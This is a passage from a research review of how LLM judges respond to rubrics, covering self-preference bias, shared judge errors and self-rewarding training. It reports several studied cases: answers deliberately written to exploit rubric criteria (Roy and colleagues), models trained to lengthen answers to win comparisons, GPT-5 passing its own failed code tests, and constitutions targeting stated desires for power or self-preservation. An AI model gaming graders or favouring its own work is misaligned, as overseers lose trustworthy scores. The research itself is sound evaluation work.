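The long prompt changed many things at once. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) ran a cleaner test that changed a single sentence. It gave five open models pairs of answers under three criteria. The standard criterion asked for the better or correct option. The strict one added that a response with any material factual or instruction-following error should lose. The evidence-first one told the judge to check factual support and compliance with the instructions before choosing. The study also showed each pair in both orders, which made six conditions per pair.

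The three criteria should often lead to the same verdict. In one example, a user asks for a password of eight characters, and one response gives a password of ten. That response should lose under any of the criteria, so a judge whose verdict changes with the criterion is probably unreliable on this item. The strict criterion gives less guidance when both responses contain an error, because both should lose and the judge must still pick one.

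Ba and colleagues were looking for a warning sign of wrong verdicts, and did not report how many verdicts each criterion changed. They described the log-odds that a judge prefers answer A, which is the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B, as

a·q + b + δ + κ + random error

Here q is the preference that the judges share for this pair, a is how strongly the judge follows it, and b is the judge's general lean towards A. A new condition has an effect δ shared by all judges, plus an effect κ specific to each judge, and both are the same for every pair of answers.

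This makes the measure good at spotting close calls. If a condition adds 0.5 to the log-odds, a judge that was 50% sure moves to 62%, while one that was 95% sure moves only to 97%. The researchers combined this sensitivity with two other signs of doubt. On LLMBar, a benchmark for following instructions, the majority verdict of the five judges was wrong on 37.1% of all pairs, but on only 23.8% of the half that the combined score rated safest. The best of the four simpler methods they tried left an error rate of 26.5%.

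The same design makes δ a poor measure of whether judges obey a stricter standard. Strictness should count against whichever answer contains the error, which is sometimes A and sometimes B. Because δ measures the average shift towards A, these effects largely cancel, and the statistical model treats what remains as random error. A judge could therefore follow the strict criterion perfectly and still show a δ near zero.

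### Exchanging the whole rubric

Roy and colleagues went further and replaced the entire set of criteria while keeping the judge fixed. They compared seven rubric sets, derived by different methods from human preferences or task descriptions. Three judges used each set to predict which of two answers people had preferred, on held-out pairs from four collections. Each prediction was the majority vote of five runs, which removed much of the noise.

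When the judge read a whole set and gave one verdict, accuracy differed between the best and worst sets by 3.4 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, and by 2.6 for Kimi K2.5. Changing the judge while keeping the same set moved accuracy by 2.9 to 5.1 points. The choice of set and the choice of judge had small effects of about the same size on average accuracy.

Similar totals can come from different verdicts, as in Yorke's repeated runs. Two rubric sets that are each right on 68% of pairs could agree on every pair, or they could make their mistakes on different pairs and disagree on up to 64% of all pairs.

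Results from one of the sets, Auto-Rubric, suggest that the judges relied heavily on their own idea of a good answer. On one collection, only 3% of its twenty criteria, or less than one criterion, applied to a typical request. Yet it had the highest average accuracy of all the sets, 68.7%. Criteria that so rarely applied can hardly have determined the judgments, and the set may have done well because the judges were free to use their own standards.

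Removing criteria helped too. Roy and colleagues' own method first chose criteria that often separated two answers, such as length, but a criterion like that may favour the answer people prefer only about half the time. When the researchers kept only the criteria that usually favoured the preferred answer, average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%. All three judges improved, but Qwen3-32B, the smallest, still predicted people's choices less accurately with the improved set than with no rubric.

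Examples and background information can matter more than the criteria they accompany, though this again depends on the judge. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score school essays that human raters had already scored. They gave the models either the raters' rubric or a version with added context and three example essays, one good, one average and one poor. In both versions compared here, the judge scored one quality at a time.

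For an argumentative essay task, the edits raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores on all five qualities, by 0.05 to 0.11. Its correlation for word choice, for example, rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama's correlation for word choice fell from 0.547 to 0.507, and on the other four qualities it fell slightly or stayed the same. Llama's scores were closer to the human scores before the edits, so the examples may have led GPT-4o to do something that Llama already did.

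Fewer examples could also hurt. The original rubric for an overall score came with 10 to 18 sample essays, depending on the task. Cutting them to three lowered GPT-4o's correlation on the same essay task from 0.437 to 0.387, but Llama's only from 0.576 to 0.571. Huynh and colleagues found that simpler prompts did not reliably make judges agree more with people. This is evidence against a general rule that shorter prompts are better, although a prompt can be long because it has many examples or many criteria, and the two may have different effects.

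### Where the criteria make a difference

Detailed criteria seem to help most when people find a quality hard to assess. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their ten judges rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity, and compared their ratings with human ratings on a seven-point scale. Human raters agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment (0.68 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Replacing the basic prompt with the long one reduced the judges' average error from 0.68 to 0.50 points on toxicity, but only from 0.39 to 0.36 on sentiment.

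The human raters had worked from a description of every level of toxicity, from "not at all toxic" to hate speech. The long prompt also explained each level, so it gave the judges something close to the raters' instructions. But it contained more worked examples too, and the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the examples. Either way, the judges could already recognize positive and negative sentences, while the boundary between "quite toxic" and "highly toxic" is partly a convention that someone has to state.

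A designer's text is less likely to change a judge's verdict when it contradicts how the judge already evaluates answers. When Bagaria and colleagues reversed a criterion, a small judge usually kept its old verdict. The gains in the other experiments came from criteria that favoured answers people already preferred, so they are weak evidence that a designer could make a judge reward something unusual, such as an answer most people would like less.

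Criteria also matter when an answer has been written to exploit them. Roy and colleagues had a model write 500 answers per criterion that were meant to score highly while violating its purpose. DeepSeek-V3 scored them from 0 to 10, and an attack counted as successful if it scored at least 7 and another model confirmed the violation. At first, 46.4% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers then edited the criteria, for instance by adding a limit on the score or a clause about what not to reward. They kept an edit only if it reduced successful attacks without lowering judges' agreement on a set of development examples.

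The edits cut the success rate to 36.0%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed, from 65.0% to 64.9%. A test on ordinary answers alone would have missed the effect of the new wording, which changed the judge's response to about one attack in ten. The exact rates are uncertain because, in a separate check, people confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits the checker reported.

This difference matters in self-rewarding training because an exploit that scores well in one round will make similar answers more common in the next. A clause that rarely affects a verdict at first may later decide many. Even after the edits, more than a third of the attacks succeeded. That fell to about 30% when the researchers dropped the requirement that judges keep agreeing.

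## Statistical studies of what explains recorded verdicts

Researchers can also look for what best predicts the verdicts a judge has already given, without changing the judging prompt. One such study can cover many judges and thousands of answers, but a good predictor need not be a cause. A judge's verdicts may correlate with its accuracy scores because it applied that criterion, or because a favorable overall impression of the answer raised all its scores.

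### From criterion scores to the overall verdict

Many judging prompts ask for a score on each criterion and then for an overall verdict. If the judge follows the rubric, its criterion scores should predict its verdict well. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) use the term "schematic adherence" for the share of variation in verdicts that the criterion scores predict.

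They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. The judge compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each criterion it chose one of five options, from A being much better to B being much better, and it ended the same reply with an overall verdict in the same form. The researchers turned these choices into numbers from 1 to 5 and fitted a linear regression:

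o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

Here o is the overall verdict, each f is a criterion score, the βs are the weights that best reproduce the judge's verdicts, and ε is whatever they fail to reproduce. The explained share is

R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²

where ô is the predicted verdict and ō the average one. An R² of 1 means that the criterion scores predict every verdict exactly, and 0 means that they do no better than guessing the average each time. A longer formula with squares and products of the scores allows for a judge that, say, cares about style only when an answer is correct. The researchers kept the better of the two results, but the longer formula added only 0.02 to 0.04.

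| Judge | Explained share |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

The five criteria were the same in every row, so the same text seems to determine some judges' verdicts much more than others'. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not apply the rubric they are given. A judge using an unstated standard would produce a low value, but so would several other things.

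Chance is the simplest explanation for a low R². A judge could score the criteria carefully and then pick its overall verdict partly at random, which would lower R² even without a hidden standard. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that an average of 13.6% of outcomes changed when judges ran again at temperature 1.0. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, ran each judge five times to measure this variation. But they use √(1 − R²) to measure a judge's bias, so random variation in the overall verdict counts as bias.

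Unreadable replies may have lowered the explained share, but they can't account for a value near 0.10. The scoring program recorded a tie whenever it could not find a score, which happened to about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores without reasoning and to 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. If a perfectly consistent judge's verdicts averaged out to a tie, and 17% of its criterion scores were lost but its overall verdicts were kept, its explained share would still be about 0.83. If whole replies were lost, the scores and the verdict would all become ties, which fit the formula well.

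The prompt also instructs the judge to decide how much each criterion should count for each task, but the regression fits one set of weights to all tasks. Suppose a judge scores half the questions on correctness alone and the other half on style alone. If correctness and style scores vary equally and are unrelated, the best-fitting regression gives each a weight of one half and explains only 50% of the variance in the judge's scores, even though the judge followed the prompt.

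This problem is smaller when the criteria are correlated. If correctness and style had a correlation of 0.93, the same formula would explain about 97%. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most criteria, but it is unclear whether these hold for single comparisons or only for averages over many. If they do hold for single comparisons, changing weights can explain very little of the shortfall.

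Such correlations also make a high explained share hard to interpret. If a judge formed one general impression and filled in every criterion score to match it, the explained share would be close to 1, even though the judge would have reached the same verdict without the rubric. GPT-4o-mini's share of 0.74 therefore shows that its verdicts were fairly consistent with its criterion scores, but not that the criteria produced the verdicts.

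When Feuer and colleagues used Arena-Hard Auto's own method to turn GPT-4o-mini's verdicts into a ranking of models, the explained share rose from 74% to 99.8%. Combining many verdicts removes much of the noise, and they warn that the result looks more certain than it is. The near-perfect fit may also be partly automatic, because the comparison included only about a dozen models and the longer formula has 20 terms, enough to fit any dozen points exactly. Self-rewarding training uses verdicts on individual answers, so the figure for the ranking has little relevance to it.

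### Predicting verdicts without the answer

If a criterion's text pushed a judge towards yes or no, someone who had read only the criterion could guess the verdict. Bagaria and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to predict verdicts from the criteria, without the conversation or the answer.

The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that had mostly ignored reversed criteria in the researchers' other experiment. It had decided whether answers from four models met criteria from HealthBench, about 43,000 of them in the main set. The classifier was PubMedBERT, a small model pretrained on medical text. The researchers trained it on 80% of the verdicts and used it to predict the rest. After they corrected for the unequal numbers of yes and no verdicts, it scored above 0.5 on standard measures, and in some cases above 0.8. The pattern was similar for criteria for research questions from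 another benchmark, ResearchRubrics.

Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so the criterion alone can help predict the correct verdict. Most medical answers would satisfy "advises the user to see a doctor if symptoms get worse", and few would satisfy "gives the correct starting dose for a child of this weight". If answers met half the criteria 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, a classifier that recognised the two kinds would predict 80% of verdicts correctly, even if the judge had read every answer carefully and never made a mistake. Bagaria and colleagues' argument that the correct verdict should not be recoverable from the criterion alone is therefore too strong.

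The researchers recognise that difficulty could explain the result, so they tried to rule it out by changing the answers. Another small model wrote two answers to each of 500 requests, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge's verdict reversed as it should have in only 37.7% of the 493 usable pairs. Difficulty can't explain this, since the criterion was the same within each pair, but some answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended.

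However, a judge might miss such differences because it returns yes for almost everything, rather than because it responds to the criterion's wording. A more direct test would be to train the same classifier on verdicts from doctors. If the text predicted the judge's verdicts better than it predicted the doctors', that would be evidence that the wording influenced the judge.

A judge's general lean towards yes can stop a criterion from influencing training. If the judge passes every answer to a request on that criterion, the criterion does not affect which answer the model learns to prefer, even if the designer gives it the largest weight in the rubric.

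### Self-preference under rubrics

Self-preference could affect self-assigned scores more directly, because the judge and the writer are the same model. Rubrics of yes-or-no criteria might limit it by leaving the judge less to decide. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with twelve models that each wrote answers and judged the answers of all twelve.

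A judge may give its own answers high scores because they are good, or because it scores all answers leniently. The researchers therefore looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and measured how often the judge wrongly passed them. They divided this error rate on the judge's own answers by its average error rate on answers from other model families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

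On HealthBench, for example, GPT-5's answers failed 12,054 criteria, and GPT-5 as judge wrongly passed 998 of them, or 8.3%. It wrongly passed 5.4% of the criteria that other families' answers had failed, so the ratio of the two rates is 1.54. HealthBench had no human verdicts for these answers, so the researchers used the majority vote of five large models as the reference. On two other benchmarks, a program could determine the correct verdicts. IFEval has instructions such as avoiding commas, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems, with each test of the code treated as one criterion.

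| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

Some judges graded their own answers more harshly than other models' answers. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were reliably above 1. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 7 wrong passes out of 32 failed instructions, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 2.53.

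On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, compared with 1.9% for programs from other model families. Yet it was the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a designer who checked only overall accuracy would have chosen it.

Strong models make subtler mistakes, which explains part of the gap but far from all of it. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four groups and zero in the easiest group. When they used only tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed, the ratio was between 5.5 and 12.3, depending on the other model.

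Checkable criteria should leave less room for self-preference because the judge doesn't have to decide what they mean. A judge can see whether a reply contains a comma, but to decide whether its tone suits a worried parent, it has to supply a standard, and it may use the one it followed when writing. This reasoning holds only if the judge can easily do the checking itself. On LiveCodeBench, a program can run the tests, but a judge reading the code has to work out the results, and if GPT-5 misunderstood the problem when it wrote the code, it may misunderstand it in the same way when it judges.

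Pombal and colleagues also used a regression to find which HealthBench criteria increased self-preference, controlling for each judge's leniency and each conversation's difficulty. The odds of a wrong pass rose more for a judge's own answers when the theme was communication (by a factor of 6.5), emergency referrals (2.2) or global health (2.1). The communication estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from about 1.1 to 38. Criteria that described a fault, and so deducted points if met, had a small effect (a factor of 1.08).

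The evidence that subjective criteria are worse in general is weaker. HealthBench also labels each criterion by the quality it checks, and none of these labels made a measurable difference. Compared with accuracy, communication quality had a factor of 0.97 and instruction following 0.95. The average ratio across the twelve judges was also slightly higher on IFEval, which has checkable instructions, than on HealthBench. However, some of the judges also voted on the HealthBench reference, which hides part of their bias and skews the comparison. Leaving each judge's own family out of the vote raised gpt-oss-120b's ratio from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67.

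Other changes to the procedure had mixed results. On IFEval, judges showed clearly more self-preference when they compared two answers directly than when they applied a rubric. Asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reason more raised its accuracy from 0.84 to 0.92 but also raised its ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6. A majority vote of five judges cut the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.15 to 4.18, but a model that relies on such a panel is no longer scoring itself.

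Overlooked faults can affect self-rewarding training because worse answers have more faults to overlook. A uniform bonus for all the model's own answers would have no effect. Suppose a model writes one program that passes all ten tests and another that passes six. If it wrongly marks 38% of failed tests as passed and makes no other mistakes, then at one point per test it gives the second program 7.5 points on average, and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.5. If it wrongly marked only 1.9% as passed, the gap would be 3.9. The correct program usually still scores higher, but programs closer in quality could easily tie or be ranked in the wrong order.

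### Many judges, one text

Judges given the same instructions differ in more ways than self-preference. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed about 350,000 scores that nine judges gave under a single 0-to-5 rubric. The answers came from 42 systems (14 models, each with three different prompts), and every judge scored every answer three times.

Anand split the variance in scores into parts due to the system, the question, the judge and their combinations. The combination of system and judge matters most here. It measures how far a judge favours particular systems beyond its general leniency. If a benchmark uses one judge and more and more questions, the other sources of error average out, but this one doesn't. The reliability of the comparison between systems therefore cannot rise above

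σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)]

For questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, this limit was 0.60. Even with unlimited questions, 40% of the variance in one judge's average scores for the systems would reflect that judge's particular leanings. The nine judges included an old model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate. Without those three, the limit was 0.80.

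These leanings seem to come from the models' weights. When Anand ran one model through two providers, the results differed by only 1.4% to 5.0% of the disagreement between distinct current models. In a separate test with five open models, judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after Anand removed differences in how they used the scale. Before this correction, the ratio was 2.92. These ratios could easily change with other models, because five judges make only ten pairs and one family had a single member.

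If model families share their leanings, then when a model trains on its own scores, its judging should change less between rounds than it would if a developer replaced the model with another company's. This is a guess, because Anand did not study training, but it fits the large effects of replacing the model in other experiments, such as the shifts in leniency that Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured.

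The instructions also affected how much the choice of judge mattered. Anand replaced the general rubric with MT-Bench's own prompt, which uses a scale from 1 to 10 and supplies reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same systems, questions and judges, the reliability limit rose from 0.62 to 0.80. The reference answers may account for much of the increase, since they give the judge information about what is correct as well as what to value.

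Asking judges which of two answers was better nearly eliminated the disagreement, with a limit of 0.986, but they favoured whichever answer came first. This test was much smaller, with four judges and eleven systems, but the lowest plausible value for its limit, 0.93, is above every limit Anand measured for scoring one answer at a time. A designer may therefore reduce the judge's influence more by asking it to compare answers than by refining the criteria.

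### Errors that judges have in common

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that judges often agree on the wrong verdict, so agreement does not show that they understood the rubric. They gave five models identical criteria and compared the verdicts with human ratings from seven benchmarks. Three were ordinary language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The other two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, return probabilities for the permitted verdicts without writing an explanation.

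The table shows average agreement for Jev and the three language models on four kinds of text. The measure gives partial credit for close scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last column compares each human rater with the average of the others.

| Texts | Judges with one another | Judges with human labels | One rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
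| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies about a given topic | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with people on all seven sets of texts scored on graded scales. Inconsistent human ratings could explain part of this pattern, especially for the dialogues, where the human raters agreed with one another less than the judges agreed with the labels. They don't explain the essay results well, because the human raters there agreed with one another far more than the judges agreed with them.

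The judges also made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 wrong verdicts that Jev had been most confident about on the graded scales. The language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

Most of the judges were also stricter than people. In the human labels, 36.3% of the essay scores were in the top two of five levels, compared with at most 4.2% for Jev and for each of the three language models. The top level for grammar was described as native-like. A judge that applied this literally might withhold the top score after a single slip that a teacher used to learners' essays might overlook.

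Human raters may also have followed conventions missing from the criteria. The judges used rewritten rubrics, while the raters used each benchmark's own instructions, so the rewriting could have dropped some of those conventions. Training on similar data could also have given the models similar habits, such as a reluctance to award top marks. Rao and Callison-Burch say their data cannot separate these explanations.

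The Decider's scores suggest that the text alone did not make the other models so strict. In one of its scoring modes, the Decider matched the human label exactly for 51.0% of the essay scores, about as often as a human rater matched the other raters (51.4%). The three language models matched it for between 14% and 30% with the same descriptions of the levels. Perplexity had trained the Decider on more than 600,000 examples, most of them from a large collection of labelled tasks. This training may have taught it how people use such scales, but the researchers regard the result as unexplained.

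Checking self-assigned scores against a second model can show a developer the errors peculiar to the first, but it may confirm errors that both make. Pombal and colleagues also found shared errors, even on IFEval's simple instructions. On the few instructions that every model's answer had failed, their five largest judges agreed well above chance about which ones to pass, although they should have passed none.

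### Why the shares are not constants

The share of variance a factor explains is specific to the prompts, judges and answers studied. All the judges in Anand's main analysis read the same rubric, so the rubric accounts for 0% of the variance in their scores. This would be true even if the rubric completely determined every score.

The prompts' share of the variance in scores grows with how much researchers vary the prompts. Suppose the judges, answers and chance together produce a variance of 1. Adding prompts whose average scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 gives the prompts a share of 0.01 / 1.01, or about 1%. If that standard deviation is 1, their share is 50%. The 1.2% that Mehrabi and colleagues reported for prompt style therefore applies to nine ways of asking for much the same thing, and prompts with conflicting criteria could have produced a far larger figure.

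The choice of answers matters in the same way. On questions that Anand had selected because they separated systems well, differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variance in the full comparison. With the same judges and rubric, these differences made up 1.9% among ten current frontier models, whose answers were much closer in quality. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges on three benchmarks and found that a judge's rank could also depend on the material, moving by as many as 14 places between benchmarks.

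The choice of systems sampled also helps explain why self-preference can look either large or small. In Anand's data, it accounted for only 0.8% to 4.8% of the disagreement between judges about systems. But whereas the judge's own model writes every answer in self-rewarding training, here it could have written the answers for at most three of the 42 systems, so even a strong bias towards them would have had little effect on the total.

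## Training experiments: what changes when the text or the judge changes

Most experiments on judging prompts examine only the judge's verdicts. Training experiments also examine the model trained on those verdicts, so they can show whether changing the text or the judge still matters after thousands of training examples. They are expensive, and researchers often train each version only once, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

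### The same text with a better-trained judge

Yuan and colleagues kept their five-point prompt fixed and trained the judge on 1,630 judgments, filtered to match human rankings from Open Assistant, a public collection in which people had ranked several answers to the same request. They also removed some of the judgments that gave a 4, because the model gave that score so often. The model then went through two rounds of self-rewarding training.

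| Measure | Before judging examples | After judging examples | After one self-rewarding round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Requests with every answer in the human order | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Rank correlation with people (Spearman) | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The judging examples raised pairwise accuracy by 13.6 points but barely raised the rank correlation. Fewer ties could explain this, because a judge that stops giving nearly everything a 4 will put more pairs in the right order and also more in the wrong order. The two self-rewarding rounds added only 3 points of accuracy but raised the correlation more than twice as much as the judging examples had. The researchers added no new judging examples in these rounds, so the gains suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows judging instructions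 better. The test set had only 541 examples, so chance could account for a change of one or two points in accuracy.

The human rankings are a separate source of the standard. Open Assistant is older than the five-point prompt, so its raters cannot have been applying the five criteria. If they tended to rank false answers last, the filter would have favoured judgments that did the same. A reader could not tell this from the prompt, because none of its five points mentions accuracy.

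Without the judging examples, the same prompt hardly worked. Scores clustered at 4, and the model sometimes failed to give a score in the required format. From the same number of requests, the researchers got 541 preference pairs in the first round and 429 in the second, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main series. The models trained on these pairs still beat the starting model but lagged far behind the main series. Some of the lag must come from having so few pairs. Measuring how much comes from worse judging would require a run with equally few pairs from the trained judge.

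Adding high-scoring answers to the training data helped little without low-scoring ones for contrast. Yuan and colleagues also tried adding 11,254 answers that had scored 5 to the ordinary training examples, with no rejected answers. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the starting model and lost 30%.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* provides a cleaner test of judge training by comparing two versions of the loop with the same five-point rubric, starting model and rule against long answers. Only one version also trained the model on preferences between its own judgments. After four rounds, that version had a length-adjusted win rate of 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 35.5% for the other. So training the judge affected the final model even though the scoring text was identical.

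It is less clear that the judge became much better. On 170 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had already compared, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the version without judge training and 56.0% for the Llama 3 model before any of this training. With so few pairs, none of these gaps is strong evidence of a real difference. Agreement with human rankings rose at first and then fell, which the researchers attributed to the model's answers becoming less like the human-written ones in the test.

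The researchers stopped training the judge after two rounds. By then, the average score it gave had risen above 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to reward a better answer. The meta-judge, which chose between two judgments, had also developed an order bias unrelated to the rubric. When both judgments gave the same score, it picked the one shown first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second.

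### Longer answers under an unchanged prompt

The prompt's fifth point is for an answer with nothing extraneous. Yet over the three versions of Yuan and colleagues' model, the average length of its answers on AlpacaEval rose from 1,092 to 1,552 to 2,552. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo roughly doubled, from 9.9% to 20.4%. The researchers acknowledge that length may have contributed, since GPT-4 chose the winners and judges tend to favor long answers.

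Zhou and colleagues repeated the method with Mistral-7B-Instruct and reported win rates with and without an adjustment for length:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |
| Win rate | 16.1% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |
| Win rate adjusted for length | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% |

After the first round, the model's answers kept getting longer and winning slightly more often, but the adjusted win rate fell almost back to where it had started. The later rounds therefore seem to have taught this model mainly to write more.

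I would be wrong to call all of this disobedience to the prompt, because the fourth point asks for a comprehensive answer.

The rubric's text gives reasons both to reward and to penalize longer answers, and the judge determines how much weight each gets. A judge can reward a longer answer under the fourth point and then also award the fifth when it should withhold it.

Settings outside the judging prompt can change the result. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports two runs of ordinary self-rewarding training that used the same judging prompt. In the fourth round, answers averaged 2,063 characters with the rule against long answers switched off and 1,806 with the rule's threshold parameter ρ set to 0.3.

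Zhou and colleagues also trained one version of Mistral 7B on the model's written verdicts under the five-point prompt, and another on the preferences implied by its own probabilities, which use no judging text. These two rewards had disagreed on about half of all pairs. Both versions started at a length-adjusted win rate of about 10.7%. After three rounds, the version trained on written verdicts was still at 10.7%, while the one trained on implied preferences had reached 14.2%.

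A likely reason is that the model could not apply the prompt. On RewardBench, its written verdicts were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Zhou and colleagues' own method, which trains the two rewards to agree, reached 24.9%, though it also used different judging prompts and a length penalty. Using one judging prompt instead of two in the last round lowered the result by 1.1 points, but this may be noise, since two evaluations of the starting Mistral-7B-Instruct model differed by 1.5 points.

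### One general principle or many specific ones

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues kept the training method and changed the text to test whether a judge needs a detailed constitution. They wrote four principles for each of five unwanted traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. They also wrote a general constitution of nine principles, all variations on choosing what is best for humanity.

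A judge with 175 billion parameters compared the same pairs of answers under each constitution. The researchers then trained one preference model on each set of verdicts, so the two models differed only in the principles behind their training data. They tested both models on questions with one risky answer and one harmless one.

The general constitution did nearly as well as the specific one on some traits. It did worst on insistence on a self-identity, where the preference model chose the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less clearly linked to the good of humanity. Designers therefore have a reason to name any quality they care about that does not follow obviously from a general principle.

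The general principles seemed to work only when the preference model also had 175 billion parameters. Since the judge and its verdicts were the same at every size, the smaller preference models must have failed to learn the standard from those verdicts. This shows that a judge's standard can fail to pass to the model trained on its verdicts, although the size threshold is probably out of date because models have improved so much since 2023.

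Kundu and colleagues then trained assistants with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the assistant trained on the general constitution and human helpfulness data almost as helpful and harmless as one trained on the older, more specific constitution. The general version was less likely to state a desire for power or survival. This comparison is less controlled, because the researchers trained the two preference models on different questions and processed the judge's probabilities differently.

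A short constitution leaves more for the judge to decide. Kundu and colleagues warn that this "offloads important normative questions to an opaque AI model". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the judge will interpret "good for humanity" using its training data, and so may favour the perspectives that appear there most often. The trained model can behave well even if its designers haven't settled what "good" means.

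### A public constitution and a company's

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared two full constitutions. One was Anthropic's own, and the other came from 1,002 American adults who proposed statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. They scored each statement by estimating the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplying the two shares. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.72, just under the cut-off of 0.723. This method favours statements that both groups like over those that only the larger group likes.

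The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human data on helpfulness, the requests and the random seed. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
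| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating (Elo) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating (Elo) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

A 22-point Elo gap means winning about 53% of comparisons, so people who chatted with the two models noticed little difference. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. That fits its constitution, but the results all come from a single pair of models, so they are not independent confirmations.

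The clearest differences appeared in individual answers. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, and the other model declined to answer. Huang and colleagues wrote such questions to bring out differences, so the answers are evidence that the constitution can change a response, but not of how often it does. They had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

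The researchers also changed the relative weight of the ideas, though they did not set out to test this. Anthropic's constitution repeats some ideas, and the word "harmless" appears in it six times. In the public version, the researchers merged duplicates so that no idea would gain weight by repetition. Some of the differences between the models may come from this rather than from what the public asked for.

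Whether principles are worded positively or negatively may also matter. *C3AI* (2025) reports that positive principles matched human preferences better than negative ones, but that trained models followed the negative ones better. More than half of the principles in the public constitution were positive, which might have made that constitution harder for the model to follow.

### Changing the rubric

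Changing the text had larger effects in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on 1,000 others. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 in every version below, but was given different material to judge from in each.

| What the judge had | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
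| The request and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the request | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote with the reference answer in view | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a rubric raised the score by 8 to 12 points. But a reference answer with no rubric raised it by almost 8, so much of the benefit may come from telling the judge what a correct answer contains. A medical rubric that names the right dose or diagnosis supplies knowledge as well as values, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

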